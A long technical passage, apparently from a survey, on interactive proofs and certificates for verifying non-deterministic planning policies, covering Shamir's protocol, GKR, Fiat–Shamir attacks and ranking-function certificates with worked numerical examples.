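Each level now adds only 3n variables (n each for m, u and v) and a short comparison. R_n has about 3n² variables, or 30,000 for a model with n = 100.

A three-bit counter shows how the halving works. Counting from 000 to 111 takes seven steps, so R_3(000, 111) should be true. The midpoint 100 splits the path into four steps and three steps, and 010 splits the four steps into two and two. Another midpoint splits two steps into single steps, which can be checked against the model.

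The condition for a strong cyclic policy follows directly. With s0 as the initial state, it is

for all s, if R_n(s0, s), then there is a goal state t with R_n(s, t).

The formula also rules out states where the policy names no action, since no path leads from them to the goal. In the example of the van that tries again every morning, the parcel is either at the depot or delivered, and the goal is reachable from both states, so the formula is true. If a flood could also destroy the parcel, the policy could lead to a third state with no path to the goal, and the formula would be false.

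Success on every run requires a stronger condition. *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022) defines a strong policy as one in which every run ends in the goal or in a state that the policy covers, and no run visits a state more than once. The formula can express this by requiring that the policy names an action in every reachable state s outside the goal, and that no outcome t of that action satisfies R_n(t, s). The counter with goal 111 passes this test, but the van fails it because the parcel is still at the depot after a failed morning.

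Standard rules of logic move all the quantifiers ("for all" and "there is") to the front of each of these formulas. The result is a quantified Boolean formula, and deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete.

If the prover named each midpoint and the verifier followed one random half, the verifier would almost always miss a single impossible step, just as it would miss a single false count in the previous section. As in sum-check, polynomials let the verifier test both halves with one random question.

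### Shamir's protocol in Shen's form

Shamir proved that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, building on the work of Lund and colleagues, and Shen later simplified the proof. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, presents Shen's version. It arithmetises the part of the formula without quantifiers as before and adds two rules. If P(x) is the polynomial for a formula A, then

- "for all x, A" becomes P(0) · P(1)
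- "there is an x such that A" becomes 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1))

These are the rules for "and" and "or" applied to the two cases x = 0 and x = 1. The whole expression equals 1 if the quantified formula is true and 0 if it is false.

Each quantifier multiplies two polynomials, which can double the degree in each remaining variable. Katz notes that for a formula with N variables and c clauses of three literals each, the degree can reach 2^N · 3c. Such a polynomial would be too large for the prover to send or the verifier to read.

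Degree reduction solves this by replacing every power of a variable with the variable itself. For example, it turns x^5y^4 + x^6 + x^7y into 2xy + x. As before, the values at 0 and 1 stay the same. Mennicke writes the operation for a variable x as

xP(1) + (1 − x)P(0),

the straight line through the values of P at 0 and 1. The protocol reduces every variable before it applies the innermost quantifier, then reduces all the remaining variables again before the next quantifier, and so on. Apart from the first set of reductions, which starts from the formula itself, no polynomial then has a degree above 2 in any variable.

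The prover and verifier remove these operations one at a time, starting with the outermost. At each stage, the prover claims that the remaining expression has value v at the field elements the verifier has picked so far.

- To remove "for all x", the prover sends a polynomial q(x) of degree at most 1. The verifier checks that q(0)q(1) = v, picks a random value r for x, and continues with the claim q(r).
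- To remove "there is an x", the parties do the same, but the verifier checks that 1 − (1 − q(0))(1 − q(1)) = v.
- To remove a reduction of x, which already has a value r, the prover sends a polynomial q(x) from before the reduction. The verifier checks that (1 − r)q(0) + rq(1) = v, replaces r with a fresh random value r′, and continues with the claim q(r′).

After the last round, the verifier itself evaluates the arithmetised formula and compares the result with the last claim. The verifier needs the fresh value r′ because the prover knew r when it chose q, so it could have chosen a false polynomial that passes the check and has the true value at r.

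### A formula with two variables

Suppose one of two bridges, numbered 0 and 1, is closed. Let x be the closed bridge and y the bridge the van takes. The van gets across if exactly one of x and y is 1. The formula "for all x there is a y such that exactly one of them is 1" means that a driver who knows which bridge is closed can always get across.

Writing "exactly one" as "(x or y) and not (x and y)" gives the polynomial

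(x + y − xy)(1 − xy) = x + y − xy − x²y − xy² + x²y².

Degree reduction turns this into x + y − 2xy. Its value is x at y = 0 and 1 − x at y = 1, so "there is a y" gives

1 − (1 − x)(1 − (1 − x)) = 1 − x + x².

Reducing x² to x leaves the constant 1. "For all x" then gives 1 · 1 = 1, so the formula is true.

A run of the protocol modulo 97 has five rounds. Negative numbers in the table stand for their remainders, so −58 is the same as 39.

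| Operation removed | Claim | Prover's message | Verifier's check | Random value | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| for all x | 1 | 1 | 1 · 1 = 1 | x = 10 | 1 |
| reduce x | 1 | 1 − x + x² | −9 · 1 + 10 · 1 = 1 | x = 5 | 21 |
| there is a y | 21 | 5 − 9y | 1 − (−4) · 5 = 21 | y = 7 | −58 |
| reduce x | −58 | 7 − 13x | −4 · 7 + 5 · (−6) = −58 | x = 3 | −32 |
| reduce y | −32 | 3 − 11y + 6y² | −6 · 3 + 7 · (−2) = −32 | y = 2 | 5 |

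The verifier then computes (3 + 2 − 6)(1 − 6) = 5 and accepts.

Reversing the quantifiers gives the false statement "there is a y such that for all x exactly one of them is true", which would mean that the van can choose a bridge in advance and get across whichever one is closed. "For all x" now turns x + y − 2xy into y(1 − y) = y − y², which reduces to 0, so the true first message is the zero polynomial. A prover who claims the value 1 has to send a line that equals 1 at y = 0 or y = 1. It could send the polynomial y, but this agrees with the true message only at y = 0. If the verifier picks any other random value, the prover's next claim is false too.

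### The error and the number of rounds

As for sum-check, Katz bounds the soundness error by adding up the prover's chances of escape over all the rounds. Each quantifier contributes at most 1/|F|, each of the N innermost reductions at most 3c/|F|, and every other reduction at most 2/|F|. The total is

soundness error ≤ (3cN + N²)/|F|.

The true value of the whole expression is always 0 or 1, so the field does not have to be larger than any count, as it does in sum-check. Any prime gives a correct protocol, and a larger prime only reduces the error. Mennicke uses a prime above the fourth power of the formula's length.

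The protocol takes N(N + 3)/2 rounds, which is polynomial but can still be large. A model with n = 100 has 30,000 variables describing its paths, which means about 450 million rounds, and encoding the model's circuits would add more. The error would be small even with 100,000 clauses, at most about 6 × 10^−29 with a 128-bit prime.

### Probability thresholds for policies that loop

A looping policy may reach its goal with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, for example if each attempt has a small chance of destroying the parcel. The formulas for strong cyclic policies and universal success ignore probabilities, so they cannot express the claim that a policy succeeds with probability at least 0.6. IP = PSPACE also covers such claims, because a computer with polynomial memory can decide whether they are true.

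Goldsmith and colleagues prove this by treating the policy and the model together as a Markov chain. If the chain is explicit, a randomised machine can settle the threshold question with memory proportional to the logarithm of the number of states. A succinct model has exponentially many states, so polynomial memory is enough. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, use a similar argument for plans with costs, such as a research project that must stay within its budget with probability at least 0.85. Their machine simulates the process randomly and tracks the accumulated cost. For a looping policy, such a machine would store only the current state and accept when it reached the goal, so its probability of accepting would equal the policy's success probability.

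The argument then relies on the theorem that probabilistic PSPACE equals PSPACE. As Haase and Kiefer define it, a problem is in probabilistic PSPACE if some randomised machine with polynomial memory accepts with probability at least 1/2 exactly when the answer is "yes". By the theorem, a deterministic machine with polynomial memory can decide the same problems, even if the randomised machine's acceptance probability is extremely close to 1/2.

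Linear equations help explain why this is possible. The success probability from any state is the average of the success probabilities from its possible next states. For the van that tries again every morning, the equation is p = 5/8 + (3/8)p, so p = 1. A succinct model may give exponentially many equations, but a computer can recalculate each coefficient as needed instead of storing them all. *Algorithms for Markov Binomial Chains* (2024) uses this idea for a class of chains with exponentially many states to compute, in polynomial space, single bits of the numerator and denominator of a chosen value.

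A definition with a threshold of 1/2 is enough because adding a random first step can shift any other threshold to 1/2. *The Stochastic Arrival Problem* (Webster, 2022) gives the construction. For a threshold p above 1/2, the new model starts the original process with probability 1/(2p) and otherwise fails immediately. With p = 0.6, the process starts with probability 5/6, so the single-day delivery's success probability falls from 5/8 to 5/6 · 5/8 = 25/48, just above 1/2. For a threshold below 1/2, the new first step sometimes goes directly to the goal instead.

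The parties obtain a formula for Shamir's protocol by applying repeated halving to the polynomial-memory algorithm that decides the threshold question. A state is now a complete record of the algorithm's memory, and the formula expresses that a path leads from the initial record to one where the algorithm outputs "yes". The same construction works for every problem in PSPACE.

The verifier checks a threshold instead of the exact probability because the exact value may be too long to write down. Suppose a policy uses an n-bit counter to flip a fair coin 2^n times and fails if any flip lands tails. It succeeds with probability 1/2^(2^n). With n = 100, the denominator has more than 10^30 binary digits. This probability can be written briefly using a power of two, but other policies may have success probabilities with no short form.

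Threshold questions can still give a client any precision it is likely to need. Haase and Kiefer point out that binary search with i threshold questions finds a probability to within 2^−i. A client with a prover needs only two claims, because the prover can first state the approximate value. If the prover then proves that the probability is at least 0.940000 and below 0.940001, the client knows the probability to within one millionth.

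Some looping systems do not need the full power of PSPACE. Webster studies a token that moves through a graph in which some points send it along a random edge and others use their edges in a fixed rotation. The combined rotation positions can give the system exponentially many states. Even so, deciding whether the token reaches its target with probability 1 is coNP-complete, so short evidence can show when the probability is below 1. Comparing the probability with 1/2 is at least as hard as any problem in PP, and Webster shows that it is in PSPACE.

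### The limits of the theorem

IP = PSPACE means that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time verifier that always accepts a true claim from an honest prover. Couillard and colleagues state that the soundness error, the probability of accepting a false claim, is at most 2^−|x|, where |x| is the input length in bits. If the model and policy take 1,000 bits to describe, this probability is below 10^−300, and repeating the protocol reduces it further.

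No interactive proof with a single prover and a polynomial-time verifier can decide a problem outside PSPACE. To prove this, Katz considers the tree of all possible conversations. Each finished conversation has value 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. Where the prover speaks, the value is the highest value among the possible next messages, and where the verifier speaks, it is the average of their values, weighted by probability. A computer can use polynomial memory to evaluate this tree and find the best chance any prover has of making the verifier accept. The calculation is the same as finding the best policy in an MDP, with the prover's messages as actions and the verifier's questions as random outcomes.

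This limit affects claims that no better plan exists. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that deciding whether any looping plan up to a given polynomial size meets a threshold is PSPACE-complete, so a prover can show that none does. A computer can decide this by trying the plans one at a time, reusing the same memory. Littman and colleagues list the same question for plans of any size as complete for EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Unless EXP equals PSPACE, no protocol of this kind can verify that every possible plan falls short.

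Couillard and colleagues note that, even with IP = PSPACE, the prover cannot avoid exponential time unless P equals PSPACE.

The protocol also does not explain why a plan works. In the example with two bridges, the plan works because the driver can always set y to 1 − x, but none of the five messages contains this rule. The final comparison uses x = 3 and y = 2, which do not correspond to any bridges. A supplier may prefer to keep the reason secret. Every problem in PSPACE has a zero-knowledge proof, from which the verifier learns only that the claim is true, and Couillard and colleagues note that their protocol could in principle take this form.

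## What the honest prover must compute

Sum-check and Shamir's protocol protect the verifier against every prover, but they are useful only if an honest prover can compute the messages. In sum-check, each message is a sum over all settings of the remaining flips. With 100 flips, the prover adds 2^99 values for each point at which it evaluates its first message. For a general formula, computing these sums is a counting problem as hard as finding the success probability itself.

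A prover who claims an exact probability presumably had to count outcomes anyway. The need to count is more surprising when the claim is that a plan never fails, because a planner may know this without having counted anything. Suppose the plan fails only if a bridge is both open and closed. The failure formula is then "x and not x", and its polynomial is x(1 − x), which equals 0 when x is 0 or 1 but −90 when the verifier picks x = 10. For a long formula, the honest messages are sums of such values over exponentially many settings of the variables, and a proof that no failure exists doesn't help the planner calculate them.

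Every known interactive proof for a coNP-complete problem requires the honest prover to solve a counting problem in the worst case. A planner with a fast logic solver may therefore find a plan and confirm that it is good, but still be unable to prove this to a verifier. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* notes that the classical protocols can still be practical when the prover has extra knowledge, such as short evidence for an NP claim. No such evidence is known for the claim that a plan succeeds in every case.

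Policies with loops are harder still. The formula for repeated halving has about 3n² variables, so a model with 1,024 states (n = 10) needs about 300. A prover that checks every assignment would have to try about 2^300, although a computer could search the 1,024 states in a fraction of a second. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 conference paper, points out that provers in the older protocols still need super-polynomial time even when the protocols are scaled down to easy problems. It presents a "doubly efficient" protocol, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work than the computation itself requires.

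### Checking a circuit layer by layer

The GKR protocol, named after its inventors, verifies the output of an arithmetic circuit, a network of gates that add or multiply elements of a finite field. The gates form layers, with the output in layer 0 and the inputs in the last layer. Each gate outside the last layer adds or multiplies the values of two gates in the next layer.

Let W_i be the multilinear polynomial that gives the values of the gates in layer i. In a layer of eight gates, W_i has three variables, and W_i(1, 0, 1) is the value of the gate with the binary number 101. Two more polynomials describe the wiring: add_i(a, b, c) is 1 if gate a adds gates b and c of the next layer and 0 if it does not, and mult_i does the same for multiplication. Then W_i(a) is the sum, over all pairs of gates b and c in the next layer, of

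add_i(a, b, c) · (W_(i+1)(b) + W_(i+1)(c)) + mult_i(a, b, c) · W_(i+1)(b) · W_(i+1)(c).

When a encodes the number of an actual gate, only one pair contributes. Both sides are multilinear in a, so the equation also holds when a consists of arbitrary field elements. The protocol starts from the claimed output and processes each layer as follows.

1. The prover claims a value for W_i at some point a.
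2. The parties run sum-check on the sum above, which leaves the verifier with random points b and c.
3. The prover states the values of W_(i+1) at b and at c. The verifier evaluates the wiring polynomials, puts everything into the expression, and compares the result with the last claim of the sum-check.
4. Two claims per layer would soon become exponentially many, so the parties merge them. The prover sends the values of W_(i+1) along the straight line through b and c as a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks that it matches both stated values and picks a random point on the line. The value there is the new claim about layer i + 1.
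5. At the input layer, the verifier evaluates the polynomial without help.

*Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) gives a version of the GKR theorem with soundness error O(D log S/|F|) for a circuit with S gates and depth D. The verifier's time grows with the number of inputs and the depth, but only logarithmically with S. According to Thaler's *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013), a naive prover needs time at least on the order of S³. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler had reduced this to S log S, and Thaler's refinement makes it proportional to S for circuits with sufficiently regular wiring. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) tests language-model agents by asking them to act as the honest GKR prover.

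The verifier may save no time if the circuit's wiring is irregular, because reading such a circuit takes as long as evaluating it. If a program with very little memory can generate the circuit, Goldwasser and colleagues have the prover compute the wiring values and prove them in a separate protocol. For any other circuit, the verifier can compute these values before it knows the input, because its random choices alone determine which values it needs. This preparation takes time polynomial in S, and the verifier can use the results for only one proof.

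### A Markov chain with N states

Fixing a policy turns an explicit MDP into a Markov chain with an N × N matrix of transition probabilities. If the chain stays in the goal after reaching it, the probability of success within T steps is an entry of the matrix's T-th power, or a sum of entries if there are several goal states. Squaring the matrix log T times produces that power, which takes a circuit of depth about log T · log N.

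Thaler gives a protocol for matrix multiplication that avoids the circuit. If C = B², the multilinear polynomials of the two matrices satisfy

C(x, y) = the sum over all states b of B(x, b) · B(b, y).

This halves paths as in the previous section, but it sums probabilities over the midpoints instead of checking that one exists. One sum-check reduces a claim about C to two claims about B, and step 4 above merges them into one.

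For the van that tries again every morning, let state 0 be "at the depot" and state 1 "delivered". Multiplying the probabilities by 8 gives a matrix A with rows (3, 5) and (0, 8). The prover claims that the entry of A⁴ from state 0 to state 1 is 4,015, which means the parcel arrives within four mornings with probability 4,015/4,096, or about 0.98. The parties calculate modulo the prime 4,099. The polynomial for A is 3 − 3x + 2y + 6xy.

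| Step | Claim | Prover's message | Verifier's check | Random choice | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A⁴ | A⁴(0, 1) = 4015 | 495 + 2611b + 414b² | 495 + 3520 = 4015 | b = 2 | A²(0, 2) · A²(2, 1) = 7373 |
| Merge | A²(0, 2) · A²(2, 1) = 7373 | 101 + 8t − 36t² | 101 · 73 = 7373 | t = 3 | A²(6, −1) = −199 |
| Split A² | A²(6, −1) = −199 | −15 + 173b − 342b² | −15 − 184 = −199 | b = 2 | A(6, 2) · A(2, −1) = −1037 |

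The merging step uses the line (2t, 2 − t), which passes through (0, 2) at t = 0 and (2, 1) at t = 1. At the end, the verifier computes 61 · (−17) = −1037 from A alone and accepts, without ever seeing A² or A⁴. All three messages have degree 2, so a false claim passes with probability at most 6/4,099, about 0.15 per cent.

The savings appear in larger chains. With 1,024 states and a horizon of 2^20 steps (about a million), the textbook method needs 20 squarings of a billion multiplications each. The verifier reads the million entries of the original matrix, receives about 1,000 numbers from the prover, and does a few million operations, several thousand times fewer than direct computation. The honest prover must still do the squarings, but the proof adds only about N² operations to each. An older test by Freivalds also checks a matrix product in about N² operations, by multiplying both sides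 by a random vector. However, it would require the prover to send all 20 matrices, about 20 million numbers.

For short horizons the client hardly needs a prover, because it can track a list of N probabilities through the chain itself. Each step takes N² operations, so ten steps take about ten million.

In a succinct model with n variables, N is 2^n and the prover's work is exponential again. The matrix protocol still improves on Shamir's, because when applied to computations with polynomial memory it gives another proof of IP = PSPACE, with a prover whose time is exponential in n rather than in n². But the prover has to process the whole matrix even if the computation visits only a tiny fraction of its states. *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) gives a protocol that avoids this work for computations that run in polynomial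 time and use memory of at most a small power of the input length. Its prover runs in polynomial time, its verifier runs in almost linear time, and the number of rounds is constant. A supplier could use it to prove the result of a long simulation that needs little memory, without computing anything for states that the simulation never enters.

### The precision of exact probabilities

Counting operations doesn't account for the size of the numbers. If every transition probability is a multiple of 1/8, a probability after T steps is a whole number divided by 8^T. For T = 2^20, the numerator can have 3.1 million bits, or 393 kilobytes. Storing the exact matrix before the last squaring would take about 200 gigabytes.

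The verifier can avoid most of this burden by choosing the prime at random after the prover has stated the numerator. A false numerator differs from the true one by a number with fewer than 25,000 128-bit prime factors, and there are about 2 × 10^36 primes of that length. The probability that the two numerators have the same remainder when divided by the chosen prime is about 10^−32. After the first message, every number in the protocol takes 16 bytes. But the prover still has to find the exact numerator.

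Rounding is the usual remedy in numerical work, but it changes what the proof shows. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observe in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* that existing systems for real-valued data prove the result of a rounded computation and guarantee nothing directly about the exact one. Building on an approximate sum-check by Bitan and colleagues, their preprint presents a version of GKR in which both parties round. The verifier always accepts an honest prover's claim if it is within a small distance Δ0 of the exact value, and with high probability rejects any claim that is off by more than a larger distance Δ. A client who needs a 60 per cent chance of success and receives a claim of 62.5 per cent could set Δ to one percentage point.

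Rounding gives a cheating prover new opportunities. Over a finite field, a false message is correct at a few points and wrong everywhere else. With approximate numbers, it can be nearly correct at many points, and the prover can shrink its error a little in every round until it falls within the verifier's tolerance. Das and colleagues restrict all evaluation points to complex numbers of absolute value 1, where they can bound the chance of this. They set the tolerances backwards from the input layer so that a large error in the output survives every rounding. The precision they prove sufficient grows in proportion to the circuit's depth, up to logarithmic factors. For repeated squaring, the depth grows with log T, whereas the length of the exact numerator grows with T.

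### Proofs that others can check

As with the graph protocol, the record of an exchange convinces only the party that picked the random numbers. Suppose a supplier shows a regulator the following record of sum-check for the single-day delivery, modulo 97. The prover claims 6 successes and sends 4x1 + 1, and the verifier picks r1 = 0. The prover then sends x2, the verifier picks r2 = 5, the prover sends 5x3, and the verifier picks r3 = 7. Every check succeeds, including the final one, since g(0, 5, 7) = 35, but the true count is 5. Whoever wrote the record chose r1 = 0 because the false first message agrees with the true one there.

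Shortening the exchange does not solve this problem. Goldwasser and colleagues use a method of Kalai and Raz to reduce their protocol to one question and one answer. The method uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading a database entry without revealing which one. Each of the prover's replies depends on only about log S recent random bits, so the prover can tabulate its replies to all possible questions. The verifier then retrieves the ones it needs. A prover that lacks the computing power to break the encryption never learns the questions and cannot adapt to them. But only the verifier who knows the secret questions can check the answer.

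The Fiat–Shamir transformation lets anyone check the record, because a hash determines r1 and the supplier can no longer choose 0. The supplier can still try different first messages. For a claim of 6, 96 lines pass the first check and cross the true line somewhere, and each has a 1 in 97 chance that the hash gives the crossing point. Trying all of them succeeds with a probability of about 63 per cent, while a prover in the interactive protocol gets one attempt and succeeds with a probability of at most 3.1 per cent.

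A large field makes this search very unlikely to succeed. In the example with 100 flips and a 128-bit prime, each hash helps a cheating prover with probability at most 50/2^127, so even 2^80 attempts succeed with probability below 10^−12. This calculation treats the hash function as random, but a real hash function is a fixed program. Cryptographers had long known of artificial protocols that are sound with a random function but unsound with any real hash function.

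In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov published *How to Prove False Statements*, an attack on the Fiat–Shamir version of a widely studied GKR-based proof system in which the prover may add private input to the computation. For any hash function, they construct a circuit about which a prover can prove something false. The circuit computes the hash itself, so it can determine the point r at which the verifier will test the output layer and adjust its outputs accordingly. For example, if two output gates have the values r and r − 1, their multilinear polynomial has the value (1 − r) · r + r · (r − 1) = 0 at r, so a prover can claim that both outputs are 0, pass the test at r, and answer honestly from then on. In the interactive protocol, the verifier picks r only after the prover has claimed the outputs, so the circuit cannot compute r in advance.

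The attack also works on useful computations. Given any circuit and any desired output, an attacker can build a second circuit that computes the same function but for which a prover can produce an accepted proof of that output, even if the output is wrong.

Cryptographers disagreed about how much this matters in practice. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* called the result exciting in theory but predicted no practical attacks, because the situations it covers are still "highly contrived". A series of blog posts took the result more seriously. *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) says that idealised hash functions sometimes give people confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in reality. *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* adds that the argument will rely on recursive proofs, which prove that someone has correctly checked another proof. Their circuits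 therefore have to compute the hash function as part of their normal work.

A client who builds the circuit from its own model is safer than one who accepts a finished circuit from the supplier, because a model of roads and ferries does not need a hash function. Testing the supplier's circuit on examples would not reveal the attack, since the malicious circuit gives the right output for every input.

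## Invariant and ranking-function certificates for strong cyclic policies

A sum-check proof needs a live exchange or a hash function. For many strong cyclic policies, a prover can instead write a certificate that anyone can check alone and that shows why the policy works. The certificate consists of an invariant I and a ranking function r. The invariant is a set of states that contains the start state and that the policy never leaves. The ranking function gives each state in I a non-negative integer that measures its distance from the goal, and only goal states may have rank 0. The policy stops when it reaches a goal. The verifier checks three conditions.

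1. The initial state is in I.
2. In every non-goal state in I, the policy names an action that is possible there, and every outcome of that action is in I.
3. In every non-goal state in I, at least one outcome has a lower rank than the state itself.

The conditions compare each state only with its immediate outcomes, so the verifier never has to follow a path.

A strong policy, which reaches the goal on every run, must meet a stricter version of condition 3 in which every outcome has a lower rank. The rank then falls at each step, so the policy reaches the goal within r(s0) steps, where s0 is the initial state.

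Computation tree logic, a language for describing branching behaviour, expresses the strong cyclic property as AG EF goal. AG means "in every state that any run can reach", and EF means "some continuation eventually reaches". The invariant covers the AG part because it contains every state the policy can lead to. The ranks cover the EF part because following outcomes that lower the rank leads to the goal. A strong policy satisfies AF goal, which means that every run eventually reaches the goal.

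### A robot that fetches a box

A robot has to fetch a box from a shelf. In state A it has no box, and the policy's action is to pick up the box. The robot either grips it, which leads to state B, or misses and stays in A. In B the action is to carry the box. The robot either arrives at the goal or loses the box, which ends up back on the shelf and returns the robot to A. The prover supplies the invariant {A, B, goal} and gives these states the ranks 2, 1 and 0, respectively.

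| State | Rank | Action | Possible outcomes | Outcome that lowers the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | pick | A (rank 2), B (rank 1) | B |
| B | 1 | carry | goal (rank 0), A (rank 2) | goal |

The start state, A, is in the invariant, and no outcome leads outside the invariant, so the verifier accepts. The policy is not strong, because a strong policy needs a rank that falls with every outcome, and picking can leave the robot in A.

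Now suppose a programming error makes the robot put the box back on the shelf whenever it is in B. The only outcome in B is then A, and the check fails because the rank rises from 1 to 2. The prover cannot fix this by choosing other ranks, because state A requires r(B) < r(A) and state B requires r(A) < r(B). The first requirement holds because the only other outcome in A is A itself, which cannot lower the rank.

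A different fault arises if a box can break when the robot drops it, which adds a state C where no action is possible. Condition 2 then fails at B if the prover leaves C out of the invariant, and at C if the prover includes it. The verifier examines every outcome in the model, so it finds the fault no matter how rarely boxes break.

In the model with the breakable box, A and B could keep their ranks if C had rank infinity. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) use ranking functions of this kind in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, along with certificates for numerical bounds. They prove that a finite rank guarantees a positive probability of reaching the goal, and they verified the soundness of their certificates in the proof assistant Isabelle. The finite ranks of A and B therefore prove only that the robot may succeed. To guarantee success with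 probability 1, we also need the invariant, which ensures that every state the robot can reach has a finite rank.

### From local checks to probability 1

Let R be the highest rank in I, and let e be the smallest probability of any outcome that can occur under the policy. In a state of rank m, some outcome with probability at least e lowers the rank. The same is true in the next state, and so on, until the policy reaches a goal after at most m steps. From every state in I, the policy therefore reaches a goal within R steps with probability at least e^R. If it does not, it is still in I by condition 2, and the same bound applies to the next R steps. The chance of missing the goal for kR steps is therefore at most

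(1 − e^R)^k,

which approaches 0 as k grows. The policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

If picking and carrying each succeed with probability 1/2, then R = 2 and e^R = 1/4. The chance that the robot has not delivered the box after 20 steps is at most (3/4)^10, or 5.6 per cent. The exact figure is 1.7 per cent. The proof also bounds the average number of steps by R/e^R, which is 8 here, while the true average is 6.

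A policy with a valid certificate can still be useless in practice. For example, a policy might flip a fair coin until it comes up heads 100 times in a row. The number of heads still needed is a ranking function because each flip can lower it by 1, although tails resets it to 100. The policy succeeds with probability 1, but it needs 2^101 − 2 flips on average, which would take about 80 trillion years at a billion flips per second. A client with a deadline needs a bound on the number of steps or on the probability of success by a given time.

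In a finite model, every strong cyclic policy has a certificate. The prover can let I be the set of reachable states and r(s) the length of the shortest path from s to a goal. The first step of that path leads to a state whose rank is lower by 1.

### Fairness and opponents

If a model lists possible outcomes without probabilities, there is no e to use in the proof, so planners assume fairness instead. In *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT*, Geffner and Geffner call an infinite run fair if, whenever a state occurs infinitely often, each outcome of the policy's action in that state also follows it infinitely often. A policy is strong cyclic if all its fair runs reach the goal. In *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains*, Jensen and Veloso (2011) state the assumption less formally, saying that the plan achieves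 its goal if every loop eventually ends.

The certificate is also sound under this assumption. Suppose a fair run stays in I forever without reaching a goal. Because the model is finite, the run visits some states infinitely often. Let s be one of these states with the lowest rank. By fairness, the run also visits a lower-ranked successor of s infinitely often, which contradicts the choice of s.

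When the probabilities are fixed and positive, runs are fair with probability 1. This also holds when outcomes depend on earlier ones, as long as each outcome has a probability of at least some fixed e > 0 every time, whatever happened before. If the probabilities can shrink, the guarantee may fail even though every outcome remains possible. Suppose the robot's gripper wears out, so that its first attempt to pick up the box succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9, the third with 1/16 and so on. The probability that it never succeeds is then 3/4 · 8/9 · 15/16 · …, which equals 1/2. A model that lists only the two outcomes of picking doesn't include these probabilities, so the verifier has to know from some other source that fairness is a reasonable assumption.

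The guarantee fails if an opponent picks the outcomes, because the opponent can make the robot miss the box every time and stay in A forever. The certificate still passes all three checks, because they require only that a good outcome exists. Against an opponent, the client should require the stricter condition for strong policies.

For problems that contain both chance and an opponent, Geffner and Geffner combine the two rules. At least one outcome of each fair action must lower the rank, and every outcome of each unfair action must lower it. Their example is a grid with three rows and two columns. An agent in the left column tries to cross to the right column, where an adversary blocks the way. The agent's moves up and down carry it a random distance of up to two cells, while the adversary moves at most one cell per turn. The agent wins by moving until it is two rows away from the adversary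 and then crossing. This policy isn't strong, because the agent's moves may keep failing. It isn't strong cyclic in the usual sense either, because the adversary may not behave fairly.

### Certificates written as formulas

A table of ranks has one entry for every state in the invariant. For a succinct model with 100 variables, the table could have 2^100 entries, so the prover has to write I and r as formulas or circuits. The circuit for I takes a state and outputs true or false, and the circuit for r outputs the rank as a binary number.

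Even very long plans can have short certificates of this kind. A 100-bit counter that starts at all zeros and stops at all ones takes 2^100 − 1 steps. If s is its current value, the number of steps left is 2^100 − 1 − s, which in binary is s with every bit flipped. The circuit for the ranking function r therefore needs only 100 "not" gates, and the invariant I can contain every state.

An invariant can also leave out facts that no longer matter. In Geffner and Geffner's example of the leftover spares, a car drives along a road with m stretches and a spare tyre at every location. Each stretch may cause a flat, and the car can then continue only after using the spare where it stopped. A suitable invariant ignores the spares behind the car and requires only that every location ahead has its spare, and that the current location has one if the car has a flat. The rank can be twice the number of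 stretches left, plus 1 if there is a flat. Driving lowers the rank by 2, or by 1 if it causes a flat, and changing the tyre lowers it by 1, so the policy is strong and takes at most 2m steps.

With formulas, the verifier can no longer go through the states one by one. Checking the certificate becomes a question about whether a counterexample exists. Let next(s, o) be the state that follows s if the policy's action has outcome o. The prover supplies a third circuit, c, which names a rank-lowering outcome for every state. A counterexample is a pair (s, o) in which s is a non-goal state in I and

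- the policy names no possible action in s, or
- next(s, o) is not in I, or
- r(next(s, c(s))) is not lower than r(s).

The certificate is valid if the initial state is in I and no counterexample exists. Anyone can test a proposed counterexample quickly, so checking certificates is in coNP. Without c, the verifier would have to confirm that every state has some good outcome, which is harder if an action has exponentially many outcomes, such as one that tosses 100 coins. If every action has only a few outcomes, the verifier can try them all, so the prover can omit c.

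Checking these certificates is also coNP-hard. The first section described a plan whose single step reaches the goal from every starting assignment if and only if a given formula is unsatisfiable. The ranks for this plan are trivial, but checking condition 2 requires determining whether any assignment leads to a dead end, which is the original coNP-complete problem.

To show that there are no counterexamples, the prover can run a logic solver and attach the solver's proof of unsatisfiability, which makes the whole certificate a written object. Alternatively, the prover and verifier can run sum-check on the claim that the number of counterexamples is 0.

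The second method combines a certificate with an interactive proof and needs far fewer rounds than Shamir's protocol. Suppose a state has 100 variables, 20 more select the outcome, and all the circuits together have 5,000 gates. Adding one variable per gate keeps the degree low, and sum-check then takes 5,120 rounds. Shamir's protocol needs about 450 million rounds for a model of this size because its formula describes whole paths, whereas the certificate reduces the claim to single steps. If no variable has a degree above 20, the soundness error with a 128-bit prime is below 10^−33.

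The honest prover's work also falls, but not always to a practical level. In general, the prover still has to sum over 2^120 combinations of states and outcomes. If it has a short proof of unsatisfiability, it can send that instead. Sum-check is useful when the proof would be too long to send but a counting program can still handle the formula.

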